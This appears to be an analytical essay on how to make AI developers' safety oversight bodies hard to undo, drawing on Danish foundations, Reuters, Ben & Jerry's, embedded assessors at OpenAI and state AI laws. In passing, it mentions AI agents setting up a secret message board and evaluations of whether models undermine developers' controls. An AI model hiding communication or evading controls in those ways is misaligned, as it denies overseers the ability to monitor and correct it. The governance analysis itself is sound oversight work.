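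In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) used a much larger sample of 394 foundation-owned companies and about 50,000 others, from 2003 to 2012. They estimate that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive past age 40, compared with 10% of the others. They generally counted companies that closed, merged or sold out as not surviving.

Part of this gap comes from the way foundations begin. A founder typically hands over a company that has already succeeded, perhaps 30 years after starting it, so a company that failed in its fifth year could not have become foundation-owned. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also looked at companies that had survived to age 30. By age 60, 80% of the ordinary companies were gone, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. Even this comparison may overstate the benefit of foundation ownership, because a company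 handed over when it was 50 years old had already survived from 30 to 50 without a foundation.

The foundation-owned companies were also more cautious. Shareholders' money financed 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at other companies. Fewer of their managers left each year, once the researchers adjusted for the number of managers at each company. But after a loss, the foundation-owned companies were quicker than family firms to part with managers, so the low turnover doesn't seem to be simply leniency.

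However, foundation-owned companies were no less likely than family firms to close or be taken over during the study. A committed family may therefore protect a company about as well as a foundation does, at least for a decade. Thomsen and colleagues also acknowledge that cause and effect could run the other way. Founders who permanently give up control probably already cared about the long term, and may have built cautious companies long before they set up a foundation.

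*What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) opposes making foundation ownership compulsory and calls converting all businesses to it "a bad idea." Thomsen and colleagues think it suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own earnings. This is a serious obstacle to copying the model at an AI developer. Carlsberg can fund its expansion from beer sales, but Anthropic and OpenAI have needed tens of billions of dollars from outsiders, who want something in return.

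### Why Danish foundations are hard to undo

Under Danish law, the founder's gift to the foundation is irrevocable, and nobody can dissolve the foundation while its purpose is still valid, except in bankruptcy. McCallum objected that the creator of a body can always undo it, but here the founder has no right to amend the foundation and has usually died.

A public regulator supervises the foundations lightly. It checks that they follow their charters and the law, and they must file audited accounts that disclose any dealings in which a director has a conflict of interest. It cannot intervene in business decisions, and it can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include running a company badly. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case, in which someone had created a foundation to evade creditors. Private citizens generally lack standing to sue. The foundations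 therefore seem to last mainly because the law makes them hard to end, not because the regulator watches them closely.

Entrenchment did not help Denmark's foundation-owned banks. A 1988 law let savings associations become listed companies controlled by new foundations, and only 6 of the 17 that converted were still in business in 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, partly because the foundations' directors had monitored them poorly. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that directors work harder when they see themselves as heirs to an admired founder, and these directors had no such founder. They had no data to test this idea. The banks are a warning for AI because their foundations were secure from outsiders but still failed at monitoring, the task most like a safety committee's.

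### A foundation that lasts may have promised little

The foundation that owns the paint maker Hempel has a typical charter. Its first purpose is to secure the company "on a sound business and economic basis," and it gives to charity from the profits after that. The Novo Nordisk Foundation aims to provide a stable basis for the company's business and support medical research and other good causes. A foundation like this keeps its promise by keeping the company and collecting dividends. Refusing a takeover bid may cost it a lot of money, but it rarely has to stop the company from selling a profitable product.

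The Danish studies measured survival, debt, staff turnover and profit. None measured how often a foundation made its company give up revenue to protect the public, which is the promise at issue in AI. A brewery's survival for 140 years under a foundation doesn't show whether the foundation would have kept such a promise.

Legal scholars distinguish between companies that a nonprofit controls to earn income and companies that it controls to serve a social purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* puts Anthropic in the social group and says OpenAI has evolved in a different direction. The description of OpenAI is debatable, since its charter requires directors to ignore profit on questions of safety and security. But the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and finances its charitable work from that stake, so it shares some of a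 Danish foundation's reasons to want high profits.

### The Reuters founders' share

In 1941 the British newspaper groups that owned the news agency Reuters agreed that it would never pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction, and that its news would stay independent and free from bias. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it had to protect this promise from future shareholders, who would have more reason to break it.

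Reuters created a single founders' share and gave it to a separate company run by trustees. The share had almost no financial value, but the trustees could use it to outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take control of Reuters or change the share's rights. Reuters' rules also barred any shareholder from owning 15% or more of the company.

The main test came in 2007, when the Canadian publisher Thomson agreed to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business. The trustees agreed to exempt Woodbridge from the ownership limit, and Woodbridge promised to support the Reuters principles. The purchase closed in 2008, and the founders' share still exists at Thomson Reuters.

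The clause worked in that the buyers could not proceed without the trustees and had to make a commitment to them. Whether the promise survived is less clear. One family now controls the company, which the 1941 agreement ruled out, though the trustees could reasonably think that a patient owner with a duty to respect the principles was safer than a series of hostile bids. A veto is also unusually well suited to a change of control, which is rare and public and takes months, so trustees with other jobs have time to study it. They would have much less time to study an AI model due for release in two weeks.

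### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

In 2000, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, known for its progressive politics, agreed to be bought by the consumer goods company Unilever. The terms protected Ben & Jerry's social mission and what the contract called the "essential integrity" of its brand. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes in detail how the arrangement worked and how it collapsed.

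Ben & Jerry's kept an eleven-member board, with nine directors who were independent of Unilever and chose their own successors. Under the shareholders' agreement, the board had primary responsibility for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. If Unilever broke the agreement, Ben & Jerry's could ask a court to order it to stop.

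For about 20 years the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says, for example, it stopped the closure of a Vermont factory in 2008. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories and not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive added a line saying the brand would stay in Israel in some other form, and the independent directors publicly objected that they had not agreed to it.

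Several American states sold their pension funds' Unilever investments in protest. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within days, but it had also just reported disappointing results, so the boycott explains only part of the fall. Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, but even more was happening at the company during that time.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with Avi Zinger, the Ben & Jerry's licensee in Israel, by transferring the local business to him, including the Hebrew and Arabic trademarks. He can sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever the next month, and they settled in December without a ruling on whether the transfer had broken the agreement. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and, in a later amendment, $2 million a year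 for Palestinian almond farmers for at least ten years. That comes to at least $25 million, a small cost for the reversal given that Unilever was then worth more than $100 billion.

The settlement led to more disputes. In March 2024, an arbitrator found that Unilever had reasonably refused to fund two groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. The board sued again that November, alleging that Unilever had blocked other donations and suppressed its statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims. In 2025, Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity with ties to the board, saying its trustees had resisted an audit.

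Unilever moved its ice cream brands to a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Magnum said it would appoint a new independent chair, who would choose new directors. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge the changes.

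| | Protected promise | Clause | Who could enforce it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish industrial foundations | Keep the company going under the foundation's control | Irrevocable gift of controlling shares | Foundation's directors; a regulator polices the charter | Long survival and roughly ordinary profits |
| Reuters | No single interest controls the agency; unbiased news | Founders' share that can outvote all others; 15% limit on holdings | Trustees | Trustees approved a controlling owner |
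| Ben & Jerry's | Social mission and integrity of the brand | Self-chosen directors with power over uses of the trademark | Independent directors, in court | Owner transferred the disputed business; all independent directors had left by early 2026 |

### Why Fried and Reiter rank Anthropic above OpenAI

Fried and Reiter use the case to argue that oversight bodies can do too much. Nobody can dismiss the members for poor judgment, and a goal like benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward progress toward it. The members may then harm investors and set back their own mission at the same time, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk." Their argument questions the common criticism that oversight bodies do too little because the company needs investors' money.

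They count only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians of a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, whose controlling nonprofits want the companies to make money. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia does not qualify either, because it has a mission but no outside investors. They do not discuss Reuters, whose trustees could override investors on one narrow question.

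Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened to OpenAI's board when it dismissed Sam Altman, at least partly for the sake of safety. He returned, and several researchers worried about safety later left. They think the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025 leaves the risk in place, because investors still have no practical way to remove the foundation's directors.

Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic less risky for two reasons. Its trustees are allowed to weigh profit alongside the mission. They also have less power, since they elect only a majority of the board, have few vetoes, and can lose their position if enough stockholders vote to change the trust. Fried and Reiter call this last provision a "kill switch." They expect it to deter trustees from acting unreasonably and doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really in danger.

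This ranking measures the risk to investors, not how well each body keeps a company's promises. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the kill switch also makes Anthropic's trustees more likely to do too little. Their confidence in investors assumes that people will recognize a real danger, but the trustees and the stockholders would probably disagree about whether the model was dangerous.

The paper also predates Anthropic's stock market listing. Fried and Reiter expected new share sales to dilute the founders and make them less able to block the kill switch. Instead, the founders obtained 50.1% of the general vote, which may give them more influence over whether the kill switch is used, depending on whose votes count.

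The Ben & Jerry's case can also be read as showing that the directors got the opposite of what they wanted because Unilever could bypass them, first by transferring the trademarks and later by leaving the company to an owner that rewrote the bylaws. A board with firmer control of the trademarks might have harmed investors just as much, but sales in Israel would probably have ended. Fried and Reiter reply in part that the boycott was never the directors' business, because the protected mission was historical and nonpartisan and had nothing to do with the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The contract allowed the mission to evolve, but only consistently with its past. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper covers, which is a reason to treat its account of the directors with some care.

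Three companies are too few to support a general rule, and OpenAI is a doubtful example of a mission backfiring, since the dismissal may have had more to do with trust than with safety. But the paper does identify a real danger in making an oversight body impossible to remove. When Ben & Jerry's set up its board in 2000, nobody would have guessed what its members would be fighting over in 2021. The people who write an AI developer's charter today likewise can't know who will interpret it in 2047.

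Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. Gioino reports that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati adopted no such structure at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. If the prediction is right, a developer with a strong oversight body will mostly compete with developers that have none. Fried and Reiter think the public would then gain little, because rivals would quickly take up any profitable work that developer gave up.

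## Which features and outside parties make a body costly to undo

Ben & Jerry's independent directors chose their own successors and could sue their owner, yet by early 2026 all of them were gone. Each protection blocked one way of undoing the board but left others available. Most features that researchers propose for AI developers have the same weakness, so each needs checking against all five ways of undoing a body: abolishing it, changing its powers, replacing its members, cutting its money or information, and ignoring it.

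Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) reviewed the main design choices in *How to design an AI ethics board*, seven months before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. They see advantages in a board that is a separate legal entity, because it can hold the company to a contract, but they expect few companies to agree to give up that power. A board made up of employees gets information more easily, but senior management can disband it at any time.

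### What each feature blocks

**Requiring the body's consent to charter amendments** stops a company from abolishing the body or reducing its powers. This requirement is why Meta can't rewrite the Oversight Board's charter alone. It doesn't help with decisions the charter never covered, such as Meta's new content rules in 2025. It also gives little protection if the company can first replace the members with people who will consent.

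**Members the board chooses itself.** Schuett and colleagues favor letting a board appoint its later members, because otherwise the company could gradually change the board's direction. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for a decision the company disliked. These rules block most replacements, but members could still be disqualified by new eligibility rules, as three Ben & Jerry's directors were by a nine-year limit, or pressured to resign, as members of OpenAI's board were in 2023.

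**A body is harder to undo when it controls its own money.** Meta can't take back what it has already paid into the Oversight Board's trust, but it can decline to pay more. The amount also matters. Schuett and colleagues report that Axon paid its ethics advisers $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, which is reasonable for occasional advice but would not pay for an independent check of a model's test results.

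Anthropic's trustees have a right to request the information they reasonably need. A right like this makes it harder for a developer to withhold information from an oversight body's members, but they have to know what to ask for. Nobody would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents had set up a secret message board. A duty to report certain events without being asked would work better. Members could also sit in on research meetings, although they may find it harder to oppose the staff as they get closer to them.

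**Power to stop a release.** A company can ignore a body that lacks this power without breaking any rule. Even a binding contract can't physically prevent a release, as Schuett and colleagues point out, and at worst the company would be legally liable for breaking it. If releasing a model two weeks early would earn $300 million, a $50 million penalty would not deter the company. Voting rules also matter, because a very high quorum makes it hard for a body to decide anything. Members also need to be able to meet quickly. The Oversight Board's bylaws required eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting, but only two days for a remote one.

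Publishing a body's rules and the reasons for its decisions lets outsiders notice when a company has changed or ignored the body. OpenAI's safety committee has an approval right over "safety and security" matters, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company has never publicly explained what it thinks that phrase covers. If OpenAI decided that a military contract fell outside it, nobody else could check that decision. Even with full publication of the rules, a company that doesn't mind bad publicity can still change or ignore the body, and the body can't publish evidence that would help an attacker.

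**Delay before changes take effect.** If changes to a body's rules take effect six months after the vote, a company can't change them in time to respond to a rival whose release is two weeks away. The company can still correct mistakes, which a permanent ban on amendments would prevent. The weakness of a delay is that a company can change the rules before it has a dangerous model, when fewer people are paying attention.

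A company needs only one gap in an oversight body's protections to undo it. OpenAI's old board was legally strong in almost every respect on this list, but it was poorly informed and had no money or staff that didn't depend on the company.

### Who would defend the body

Most of these features work only if somebody objects when the company breaks the rules. An outside party is useful to the extent that it can see a breach, wants to object, and has the power to act.

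| Party | Can it see a breach? | Does it want to object? | What can it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Often before anyone else | Depends on the mission and on their stock | Report it, or leave together |
| Investors | Usually only once it is public | Mostly if it threatens the share price | Vote, or withhold new money |
| Customers | Rarely, unless a product fails | If it affects security or supply | Take their business elsewhere |
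| Insurers | What the company discloses | Yes, up to the limit of the policy | Raise the price or refuse cover |
| Outside assessors | Within the access they have | Yes, but they also want to be invited back | Publish, or warn the body |
| State governments | Through reports, audits and investigations | Varies with politics | Fine or sue |

Employees see the company's work most closely and have a great deal of power, which they can use to defend either the mission or the share price. Fried and Reiter cite an argument that employees paid in stock are "superstakeholders" who will care more about profit than about a social mission. If a safety board delays a model by four months and the shares fall 10%, an engineer who earns $400,000 a year and holds $3 million of stock loses $300,000, or nine months' pay, while a new colleague with very little stock loses almost nothing.

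The same engineer may also have joined because of the company's promises about safety. Which side employees take probably depends on how much they stand to lose and whether they have heard a convincing reason. OpenAI's directors gave their staff very little explanation in 2023. A body that explains why a particular model is dangerous might win more staff support, though no AI developer has really tested this.

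Individual employees can also help by reporting problems. Schuett and colleagues suggest making the oversight body a contact point for whistleblowers, such as an engineer whose manager threatens to fire them for reporting a safety flaw. They call the idea very promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. Staff have to trust the body, and at least one of its members needs experience handling such reports. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, its staff may want more assurance than a published email address provides.

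Investors are less divided. They have often invested in stages, and Fried and Reiter cite research suggesting that venture capital firms can use the next payment to push a company away from safety. A large shareholder has some reason to fear a disaster, but its loss is capped at the size of its stake. If a model did $1 trillion of damage, an investor with a $10 billion stake could lose at most $10 billion, and other people would bear nearly all the rest.

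Customers mainly want the product to keep working. Not For Private Gain points out that two of OpenAI's directors, the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. A bank's chief executive should be good at asking about security, but one whose bank has built its systems on a model also has a strong reason to dislike an order to switch that model off.

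An insurer's motive is less conflicted, because it pays when something goes wrong and gains little from an early release. It could ask for a safety committee's records before renewing a policy, or charge more if the company abolished the committee. But the limit on the policy weakens this motive for the worst accidents. An insurer that owes at most $500 million pays the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. Insurers played no visible part in the disputes at OpenAI and Meta, so their influence is mostly theoretical so far.

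### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

Outside researchers used to test most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wanted assessors to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Altman had promised "employee-like access" on September 12, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Ten days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors included time to fix problems before anyone published them.

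On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo will check whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice, using a team of six for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

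Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access and approves which staff may take part. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

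Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request the removal of intellectual property and other private information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This second limit is more serious, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing. If Transluce had spotted the problem in June, it could have warned OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee but not Hugging Face's customers.

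Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions. This protects readers fairly well from a misleading report, though they may learn only that information is missing.

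Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can also go straight to the committee. The committee gets the complete report, including the parts the public can't see. This access may turn out to be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee can halt a release but has no known analysts of its own. OpenAI could fairly easily get around assessors who can't halt a release or a committee that lacks their findings, but it would be harder to ignore the two together.

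Researchers were still disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so an employee who is afraid of being fired would probably not make contact. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

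By early December the scope was in dispute too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." Apollo had negotiated the right to complain in public. Mowshowitz is glad that the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but says it plainly falls short of Altman's pledge. Because the pilot is voluntary, OpenAI can also let the agreements lapse when they expire in a few months. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, so it has some reason to be tactful until then.

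### What state laws turn into duties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a company that breaks its own framework can face penalties. A promise that was voluntary when the company wrote it becomes a legal duty, which the state can enforce without owning shares in the company.

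But the company chooses what to promise. *Not For Private Gain* lists several commitments in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* that are missing from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the one California can enforce. The *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to stop further development if a model reaches the highest danger level, and makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also provides for outside testing, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input." OpenAI could therefore bypass its advisory group without obviously breaking the framework that carries penalties.

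New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Even the smallest company covered by the law takes in more than that in a day, so the fine alone won't deter a developer from a profitable release. The reporting requirement may matter more, because officials would learn of an incident within three days and could start asking questions.

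Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes as the first law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. OpenAI can decline to renew its agreement with Transluce, but it could not skip a compulsory audit. How useful the audits are will depend largely on who picks the auditors and how much they can see.

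None of this gives a company a reason to keep its oversight body unless its published framework gives the body a role. A developer that wanted to bind itself could write into that framework, which California enforces, that no model may be released without its safety committee's approval. Ignoring the committee would then risk a penalty as well as bad publicity. The developer could still rewrite the framework later, so this would work best with a delay before changes take effect.

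### The case against a body that nobody can undo

A body may not be worth protecting, though the argument so far has assumed that it is. Its members could make a bad decision, such as blocking a model that would help hospitals and power companies find security flaws while attackers are already using a rival's model. They could also fall under someone's influence. Part-time members who depend on the staff for information may slowly adopt the staff's view, and if members pick their own successors, that view could last for decades. If the members are merely lazy or unwise, nobody has the right to dismiss them.

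Fried and Reiter call directors who don't answer to investors "agents without principals." In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) interviewed the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita about how to make safety commitments last. Tallarita and Lucian Bebchuk have argued that ordinary directors favor shareholders because shareholders appoint them and their pay often follows the share price. Independence from shareholders removes those incentives but doesn't give directors a reason to work hard for the public.

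Tallarita also doubted in 2023 that independence would hold. AI developers need so much cash, he wrote about OpenAI, that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive." Together, these arguments suggest that a permanent body might be free to act foolishly on matters investors don't care about, yet still give in to commercial pressure over a release that puts the public at risk.

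The objection is strong against a body that can never be changed, but weaker against one that a company can change only slowly. Researchers and drafters have several ways to make such changes slow.

A sunset clause ends the body on a fixed date unless someone renews it. This limits how long a bad body can last, but as the date approaches the company can wait for the body to expire, and members who want to be renewed may go easy on the company. A safer design would let the body continue by default but allow a large majority to end it during a short period every five years. That period would be unlikely to fall just when the company had a dangerous model.

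Rising thresholds for making changes, which Anthropic chose for its trust, make the body easy to change at first and harder later. But the threshold rises whether or not the trustees have done well, so a lazy body becomes as hard to remove as a good one.

Outside review provides a check on the body's decisions without letting the company overrule them at will. For example, a court or an agreed panel could review each halt after 60 days and lift it if the body's members could not give a serious reason for it. Schuett and colleagues describe another option, in which the company's directors can override the body if they vote to do so by at least the same proportion. If a five-member body voted 4–1 to halt a release, seven directors would need six votes to overrule it. If it voted 3–2, they would need five. This rule would make a divided body easier to overrule than a united one, which seems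 sensible, but it would offer little protection at a company whose directors all want the release.

Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may check less carefully if they rely on the board to find problems. A body that is very hard to undo but reviews each model only superficially could therefore leave a company less safe than having no such body.

### Scoring a hypothetical body

Suppose a developer sets up a release board of five outside experts. The company's directors create it by resolution and can change that resolution at any meeting. They appoint all five members for one-year terms that end together each December. Releases go ahead unless the board halts them. Management sets the board's budget and decides what to show it.

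In March, the company has a finished model that the board considers dangerous, and a rival will release something similar in two weeks. Each way of undoing the board scores 0 if it would let the company release the model in time with few consequences, 1 if it would take months or have serious legal or public consequences, and 2 if it would need the agreement of someone the company does not control.

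The company then makes two changes, well before the dispute:

- It moves the board's rules into its charter and allows no amendment to them without the board's consent.
- It bars any release without the board's written approval, which the board can give only after a report from outside assessors it has chosen. The state attorney general can enforce this rule in court.

| Way of undoing the board | Before | After | Why the score changes |
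|---|---|---|---|
| Abolish it | 0 | 2 | Needs the board's consent |
| Change its powers | 0 | 2 | Needs the board's consent |
| Replace its members | 0 | 1 | Directors must wait until December |
| Cut its money or information | 0 | 1 | Without a report there is no release, but management could still hide a worrying test |
| Ignore it | 0 | 1 | The attorney general can sue, though perhaps not within two weeks |

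The one-year terms protected nobody under the old rules, because the directors could have rewritten them at the meeting where they dismissed the members. The approval rule also changes what happens if management cuts the oversight board's budget until it has no staff. The board would previously have missed the problem, and the company would have released the model. Now the company has to wait for an approval that the board can't give without staff, so the cut delays the company's own products.

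The total rises from 0 to 7 out of 10, but it is a poor guide because the company will use whichever way of undoing the board is easiest, which here is probably replacing its members. In December the directors can appoint five new members, who can then consent to abolishing the board, so the board is less protected than the two scores of 2 suggest. If the dispute had come up in mid-December instead of March, undoing the board might have taken a week.

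Letting the members choose their own successors would close this gap, but the board would then be accountable to nobody. Five-year terms, with one seat expiring each year, would be a compromise. The company's directors would still make every appointment, so they could eventually correct a board that had become foolish or captured. But they would need at least two years to appoint a majority, so they couldn't do it before the rival's model is due in two weeks.
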